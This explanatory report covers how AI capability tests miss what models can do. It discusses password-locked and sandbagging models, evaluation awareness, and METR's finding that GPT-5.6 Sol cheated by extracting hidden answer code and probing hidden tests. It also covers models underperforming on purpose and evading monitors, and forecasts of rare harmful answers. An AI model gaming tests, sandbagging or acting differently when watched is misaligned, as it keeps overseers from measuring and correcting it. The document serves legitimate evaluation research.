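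Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5. Combining fine-tuning on cleaned technical text with taking the most common of many answers gave a gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other language tests. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, so people with far less money than the developer can add such improvements after release. Some techniques also multiply the compute needed for every answer, which the section on inference budgets covers.

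The measure is undefined when a technique makes a new task possible. Researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and run the synthesis of several chemicals. A bare language model can't do that at any size, so C′ doesn't exist. Many of the abilities that worry safety testers also become possible only with added techniques.

Davidson and colleagues calculated each technique's gain only at the model size its inventors had tested, and they say it is an open question how gains change with training compute. They note that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps bigger models more, but they found smaller gains from it when they repeated the calculation on newer models.

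A technique's gain in compute can be converted into the points testers miss by neglecting it. In the first section's example, measured scores rose from 30% to 50%, and testers missed 10 points of the smaller model's ability and 15 of the larger one's. If the larger model took ten times the compute, each tenfold increase adds 20 points to the measured score, and neglecting a technique lowers the score by 20 × log₁₀(gain) points. The missing 10 points then correspond to a gain of 3.2 for the smaller model, and the missing 15 to a gain of 5.6 for the larger one. This fairly modest change in one technique's gain would be enough to carry the larger model past the 60% threshold unnoticed.

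### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Nobody can directly observe what a model can do, so researchers test elicitation methods by hiding an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, with the score achieved using the password as the measure of how much there was to recover.

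On programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the model's ability, and fine-tuning on 512 worked little better than fine-tuning on four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions written by a weaker model, the locked model outperformed its teacher but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. They point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The result also gives reason to expect trouble as models grow, since a developer may have no person or model that can demonstrate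 a task as well as the new model could do it.

Without good demonstrations, testers can still use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a teacher too weak to produce correct solutions. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each round and trained on the best 64. If it gets one answer in 20 right, about 32 are correct, which is half of the training set. If it gets one in 1,000 right, more than half of the rounds contain no correct answer to learn from.

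Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locks are a poor test of prompting because they did not try to make the models resist it. Later researchers did try. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" prepared five versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Two were "sandbagging", or hiding ability on some tests, and three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead. A "blue team" had to work out which versions were sandbagging.

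With 160 hours of work and no permission to train the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three honest ones. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but the demonstration had to come from the test in question. Training on other tasks, where the models weren't holding back, didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues had found the same, although demonstrations from one locked subject did unlock others.

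Even with training allowed, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, because the demonstration sometimes raised honest models' scores too. This made sandbagging harder to detect, but it suggests that those honest models had an elicitation gap that nobody had planted.

### Recovery rates from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

The password experiments of 2024 and 2025 each used models of roughly one size. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and measured how much of the accuracy lost without the password each method recovered on school science questions. If a model scores 10% without the password and 90% with it, and a method brings it to 82%, the method has recovered 72 of 80 points, or 90%. A figure above 100% means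 the model did better than with the password.

Besides fine-tuning, they tried two ways of editing a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Both change the signal that separates the locked state from the unlocked one. "Deactivation" sets it to zero, and "grafting" sets it to the value it has when the model is answering honestly. The table shows the average recovery in the two model families that covered the widest range of sizes.

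| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning | Grafting | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 102% | 98% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 101% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 100% | 98% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 100% | 94% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 90% | 98% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 102% | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 101% |

Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap in all eleven models, with no decline at larger sizes. Deactivation's results changed with scale, which shows the risk of choosing a method on a small model. A tester who tried it on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 would have kept it and then recovered almost nothing at 32 billion. With Gemma 2, a tester would have dropped it at 2 billion parameters and missed a complete recovery at 27 billion.

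The lock behaves like a switch that flips when the signal passes a certain level, so Le and colleagues don't think deactivation weakens with scale as such. Whether zero lies beyond that level differs from model to model, and they found no good way to predict it. Each average also comes from only a few training runs, and some varied a lot, so the middle rows for deactivation are uncertain.

Grafting has a practical weakness, because Le and colleagues took their honest value from the model with the password switched on. As *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) observes, an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. That paper's method begins with a "prefill", in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer. A prefill needs no training or demonstrations, but recovers only part of the hidden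 ability. Without any password, Le and colleagues recovered about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge, compared with about 90% when they used the password on harmless science questions and carried the result over to the hazardous ones.

None of the methods they tried could break a harder lock that added "circuit breaking", which trains the model to scramble its internal signals when the password is absent. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap, although the model still scored within 4 points of its original level when given the password. Over this range of model sizes, the type of lock made far more difference than size did.

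### Reinforcement learning pays off more in larger models

A developer who uses a small model to forecast a larger one also needs to know whether the same amount of reinforcement learning will improve the larger model more. Testing this on language models of many sizes would be very expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. A model got the reward only if it found every move in the solution.

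Their formula, published in July 2026, rests on 36 such runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles solved at the first attempt, and C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g gives the number of points that each tenfold increase in C_RL adds.

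The score depends steeply on pretraining loss. With the fitted values, f(L) is about 0.03 + 130 × exp(−12.85 L), so a loss of 0.50 gives a score of 24% and a loss of 0.45 gives 43%. The function g rises with both data and size. In refits that left out different models, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data gained 2.3 to 3.1 points more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A developer who measured the benefit of extra reinforcement learning on a small model and added it to a larger model's score would forecast too low a score.

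Shen and colleagues checked the formula by leaving out one run at a time, refitting, and predicting the missing run. The typical error was 1.9 points. They then left out every run of one size:

| Size left out | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | 1.3 points |
| 50 million | 1.6 points |
| 200 million | 1.7 points |
| 680 million | 4.8 points |

Only the last row tests a forecast for a model larger than any in the fit. That model was 3.4 times the size of the largest one in the fit, and the error was about three times as large as in the other rows. Shen and colleagues advise treating that error as the minimum to expect beyond 680 million parameters. In the run-by-run check, about half of the error came from predicting the pretraining loss, since the error fell to 1.0 point when they supplied the measured loss. A developer can therefore forecast the effect of reinforcement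 learning more accurately after pretraining than before it.

The experiments also bear on whether reinforcement learning draws out existing ability or creates new ability. Training raised first-attempt scores throughout, but when the larger models had sixteen attempts at each puzzle, it barely changed their scores and sometimes lowered them slightly. The larger models could probably already solve many of the puzzles that they learned to solve on the first attempt. On easier puzzles, training mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which looks more like a new ability, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

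Chess models with a vocabulary of 81 tokens are very different from chatbots. Shen and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints, which had seen between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Again, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss reached higher final scores, and those that had seen more data improved faster. Because this check used only one model size, it can't show the effect of adding parameters. The formula is also a straight-line approximation that fails near the top of the scale. The measured slopes shrank on the easiest puzzles, where the larger models had little room left to improve.

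### Does the gap grow with scale?

Nobody seems to have measured the ordinary elicitation gap at a range of model sizes with equal effort at each, so the evidence doesn't establish a trend in either direction. Le and colleagues came closest, and their results are flat across sizes. But they planted every lock with the same kind of brief fine-tuning, which may be equally easy to undo at any size. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, and a gap that arises on its own may be harder still to close.

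The gap between what a model can do and what testers draw out of it is most likely to grow with scale when testers reuse methods they chose on small models. They can avoid that part of the problem by trying every technique again on the larger model, including those that failed before. A shortage of people or models able to give good demonstrations is harder to fix with more effort. Other results suggest that the gap can shrink. The newer models in Davidson and colleagues' calculation gained less from chain-of-thought prompting, perhaps because they needed less help to reason in steps. The gap also closes with size for the abilities that Snell and colleagues brought out early by fine-tuning, because stronger models show them with ordinary prompts.

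OpenAI describes one-time elicitation as giving a lower bound on what a model can do. That is the right way to read a single score, but a trend drawn through several lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound on anything. Rearranging the first section's definitions gives:

C(s₂) − C(s₁) = [M(s₂) − M(s₁)] + [G(s₂) − G(s₁)]

The measured trend matches the real one only if the gap between measured and real ability stays the same size. In the running example, measured scores rise by 20 points while real ability rises by 25, so the gap widens by 5 points and the measured trend is too shallow. If the gap had shrunk, the measured trend would have been too steep.

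Developers rarely say how large they think the gap is. Anthropic once stated that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation in its tests was low. An employee who had worked on the company's safety policy then clarified that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the scores were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have changed the conclusion. This argument is reasonable for a particular model, but it has to be made again for the next one. In the running example, it holds for the smaller model, which scores 30 points below the threshold and has a gap of 10, but fails for the larger model, which scores 10 points below the threshold and has a gap of 15.

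## Do larger models behave differently because they recognise a test?

The elicitation gap can also arise when a model notices the test and responds differently than it would to an ordinary user. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". If this ability grows with scale, tests of large models will reflect ordinary behaviour less well than tests of small ones, and a trend fitted to both will be misleading.

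### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to find out whether models recognise a test is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two kinds apart. Each model answered up to five differently worded questions about a record, and the record's score was the share of answers that classified it as an evaluation.

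They summarised these scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three evaluations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real conversations score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The evaluation scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. A question that mentions tests may raise a model's scores for evaluations and real conversations alike, but adding 0.1 to all six scores would leave the AUROC unchanged because their order would stay the same.

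The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family had the highest AUROC. These companies don't publish their models' sizes, so this is a trend over releases and only loosely a trend over scale. Using the same fixed set of questions for every model lowered AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models.

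Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can have a second model search it for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of runs in some of its tests. This method gives a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because the model may notice without mentioning it.

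Testers can avoid relying on what a model says by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. To build the one they chose, they took multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model was being evaluated, and paired an answer that fits a test with one that fits real use. They then subtracted the average activations for one kind of answer from the average for the other, which gave a direction in the model's activations. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. On 400 other prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length.

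Probes and stated reasoning can disagree sharply about whether a model recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied both methods to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Probe scores were only weakly correlated with these signs (below 0.19 in every model), and in four of the six models the correlation was no stronger than for a random direction.

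### Why two studies of model size disagree

Two studies have applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to models of many sizes. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured evaluation awareness as the distance between AUROC and 0.5, and concluded that it follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size would multiply it by the same factor. That distance can't exceed 0.5, so any such law must break down at some size.

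Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found no uniform trend. The table gives the results, including how often each model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Parameters | AUROC of the best probe | Position of the best layer | Correct when asked |
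|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 33% of the way through | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |
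| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.69 | 43% | 52% |

With 200 test prompts and 200 real ones, chance alone can move an AUROC near 0.75 by about 0.05 in either direction. So the fall in Gemma 2 and the dip at 7 billion parameters in Qwen 2.5 are probably real, but the difference between the two largest Qwen models may be noise.

Both studies used the same 203 entries to build their probes and the same 400 prompts to test them, so the probing method explains little of their disagreement. The choice of models explains more. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of their main analysis, citing anomalous patterns and earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. In their appendix, Qwen's signal didn't grow with model size. They name only ten models in the four families they kept, so their count of 15 may include some Qwen models.

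The case for leaving Qwen out now looks weak. Manek gave the models the first 60% of test prompts and found that none could reproduce the rest. All 11 models also predicted the test prompts less accurately than similar questions from the same collection, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The models' training data could still have included more general material about AI testing, which neither check would detect.

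The other likely cause is sparse sampling. Chaudhary and colleagues tested one size of GPT-OSS and two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1. Only Gemma 3 had enough sizes to show a curve, and its largest model was an outlier. Their trend therefore depends largely on comparisons between families, which differ in much besides size. Their measure could also differ from Manek's in some layers. They measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe that ranked the prompts almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, would count as a strong signal. Manek took the highest AUROC, so the same probe would score near the bottom.

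The studies agree where they overlap, both finding the strongest signal in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 at its second layer. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the context of a prompt more abstractly, and so make it available earlier. A simpler possibility is that the probe was picking up vocabulary. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which has 48 layers, the signal peaked at 2% of the model's depth, which is the first layer, and Manek read activations as they entered each layer. At that point the model has only looked up a vector for each word and hasn't yet related the words to each other.

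*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives more reason for this suspicion. Devbunova trained a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, then rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. When she trained it on data that mixed format and purpose, the figure fell to 7.2%. Her standard probe differs from the one in the scaling studies, so her result doesn't refute them, but it shows that a probe can easily learn what tests look like instead of what they are for.

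A third scaling study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), avoided probes by asking 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to classify 500 chat transcripts. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, and the best model reached 0.714. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. When Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose, as Devbunova had, the best AUROC fell to 0.622 and some of the stronger models dropped to chance. There may well be a gentle upward trend with size across families, but none of these studies supports using it to forecast how well a particular larger model will recognise a test.

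### Training can raise awareness without adding parameters

Heidari and colleagues could follow this process because the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, published checkpoints from several stages of training. In the 32-billion-parameter version, 0.9% of answers showed some sign of test awareness after pretraining, 3.4% after fine-tuning on examples, and 6.1% in the final version, which reasons before it answers. The 7-billion-parameter version went from 0.5% to 3.2%. Among the finished Qwen3 models, the rate was almost the same at 8 billion parameters (5.4%) and 32 billion (5.3%).

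Commercial models show much larger changes. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite work by Apollo Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 began reasoning about graders purely through reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. This can happen without developers teaching a model about tests, because a model that works out how a task is scored will often earn more reward.

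A developer who measures awareness in an early checkpoint can therefore badly underestimate it in the finished model, even with the same number of parameters. Finished models are harder to compare because the rate depends on the test and the amount of reasoning. Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Comparing that figure with the 6.1% for Olmo does not show that awareness grew sevenfold with scale.

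### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model may recognise a test and still act as it would with a user. Researchers can look for a difference in behaviour by telling the model what situation it is in. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests with several descriptions of the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both descriptions made the models more cautious, so the result doesn't fit the simple explanation that models behave well only for graders.

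Developers have also tried to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by shifting its activations away from directions associated with tests. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly going along with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic says the model might therefore help with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggested. Anthropic also gives a less worrying explanation, that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

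Anthropic got similar results with Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested increased its cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with this awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression, so recognising tests does not fully explain the newer model's better results.

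Findings from other models conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing test-related reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which the same kind of edit changed the answers of open reasoning models little, if at all. The two studies used different tests, and an effect on covert actions may not appear in ordinary question answering.

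A short formula, again devised for this explanation, separates the two things that would have to be true for awareness to distort a safety test. Let r be the share of test prompts that a model takes for tests, and q the share of real prompts that it takes for tests. Suppose it misbehaves at rate f₁ when it suspects a test and f₀ when it doesn't. Then:

real rate − measured rate = (r − q)(f₀ − f₁)

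The first bracket measures how well the model tells tests from real use, and the second measures how much its behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. If either is zero, the test is accurate. A model that suspects a test in every conversation has r = q, so its constant remarks about being tested don't make the test less accurate.

Suppose a small model recognises 30% of tests (r) and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests (q). It misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a conversation is real (f₀) and 5% of the time when it thinks it is being tested (f₁). It therefore misbehaves in 8.5% of tests and 9.5% of real conversations. A larger model with r = 90%, q = 10%, f₀ = 8% and f₁ = 2% misbehaves in 2.6% of tests and 7.4% of real conversations. Misbehaviour falls by more than two-thirds in tests but by only about a fifth in real conversations.

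There is evidence for each bracket, but mostly from different models. AUROC studies show that many models can tell tests from real use better than chance, which is relevant to r − q. Suppression experiments show that f₀ − f₁ is positive for some behaviours in a few models. The claim that the product grows with scale is an inference, because nobody has yet measured both brackets across a range of model sizes. There is also reason for caution, because Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations between their measures of detection, behaviour and internal signals was significant.

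### How the treatment of cheating changed one model's score

Recognising a test can also affect capability scores, because a model may look for a way to get a high score without doing the task. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June while estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

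METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the task falls beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or within it.

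None of the rules gives the model's true ability. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success overestimates the model if it couldn't. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours therefore depends on extending a curve well past the longest task.

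METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable, but it uses the trend to assess the model because the model's own test had failed. The 11.3-hour figure could be far too low, so adding it to the same trend could be misleading. By METR's usual rule, the model looks roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6.

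It is uncertain how much of this is due to evaluation awareness. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment, and the detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffolding. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, and a model that cheats in a test might take the same shortcuts in deployment. Cheating also doesn't always change the score much. When Anthropic found three more "unintended solutions" in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the corrected score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

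### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also deliberately do badly, perhaps to avoid safeguards or to avoid further training that would remove the ability. The red team in the previous section trained this behaviour, called sandbagging, into some of its models. If the larger model did this and the smaller one did not, the elicitation gap would widen with scale.

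Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when instructed to underperform. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must have recognised many correct answers to avoid them. A score well below chance is a warning sign of deliberate underperformance, but a model that underperformed more carefully could score about 25% and appear not to know the answers.

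Adding a prompt sentence that told the model it was in deployment recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, which would bring the score to about 51%. Changing the model's activations recovered much less, with under 5% from the probe direction and about 25% from the best of 15 other internal features. One feature associated with Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, which suggests that some of these gains came from disturbing the model generally and had little to do with its awareness of a test.

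The result shows that a model can hide what it knows when told to, not that it would decide to do so itself. The same issue arises with GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model. Sify, a technology company, reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes underperformed without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

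If a future model chose to underperform, its written reasoning would be an obvious place to look for evidence of that choice. But OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

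## What happens when a model is used more, or given more computing per task, than in its tests?

A model can be used at a larger scale after release than in its tests, even if its parameters never change. Testers usually try hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users may send billions and let the model use far more tokens on a task than the testers allowed.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of the prompts it receives, and testers draw n prompts at random and see no failure. The chance of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound on p, the testers look for the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives:

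p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for n above 30. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Testers would need 30 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that 10 million uses would bring no more than one failure on average.

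The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. Medical researchers face the same uncertainty about side effects that nobody saw in a trial. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, seeing no cases of a suspected side effect doesn't show that a drug never causes it. Treating 3/n as an estimate of the rate is also a mistake. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff who use 3/n to assign frequencies can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

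The rule also assumes that testers draw prompts independently from the mix that users will send. A thousand rewordings of twenty requests provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated prompts.

For a single prompt, testers can estimate a rare failure rate with fewer samples by using importance sampling, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. For example, if 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original's failure rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of that order from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples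 would contain no failure 95% of the time. It doesn't predict which prompts users will send.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A prompt that gets a refusal in testing may get a harmful answer one time in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use it to forecast failures that nobody has yet seen:

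1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p, by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
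4. Extend the line to a larger n. The forecast score is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

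With the invented values a = −6.46 and b = −18.94, the line gives these results:

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Score ψ | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.86 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.51 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.15 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.79 | 11% |

Testers with 1,000 prompts could measure only the range covered by the top two rows. If they had tried each prompt once, they would probably have seen no harmful answers.

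The risk of harm depends on all the prompts a model receives, not only the worst one. If pᵢ is the chance that prompt i gets a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer across n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If 500,000 prompts each had a one-in-100,000 chance, at least one harmful answer would be about 99% likely. Jones and colleagues found that this overall chance could be high even when no single prompt was very risky.

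They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. They fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Although 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it was safer as well as more accurate.

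Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate it in a single pass. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. On multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average.

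These forecasts covered deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to billions of prompts, but checking that would cost too much. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, while real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

### When the test set lacks a dangerous kind of prompt

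*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates three sources of forecast error. Noise tends to make the forecast too high when testers fit a straight line to ten scores. If the tail bends away from that line, the forecast can be too high or too low. A test set of common prompts can also lack a rare, high-risk kind that behaves differently, which makes the forecast too low.

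Schwarzer and Niekum first tested the method on eleven unmodified models. They used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, that the dataset's moderators had marked as toxic. The risk score was based on the chance that the answer would begin with an offensive word. They fitted the line to 44 prompts, repeated each forecast 200 times with new random draws, and compared the forecast with the worst probability in a larger set. A factor of 8 in the table means the actual worst probability was eight times the forecast.

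| Model | Parameters | Under-prediction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 55 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 5 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 34 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 160 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 246 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 46 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 28 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 19 |

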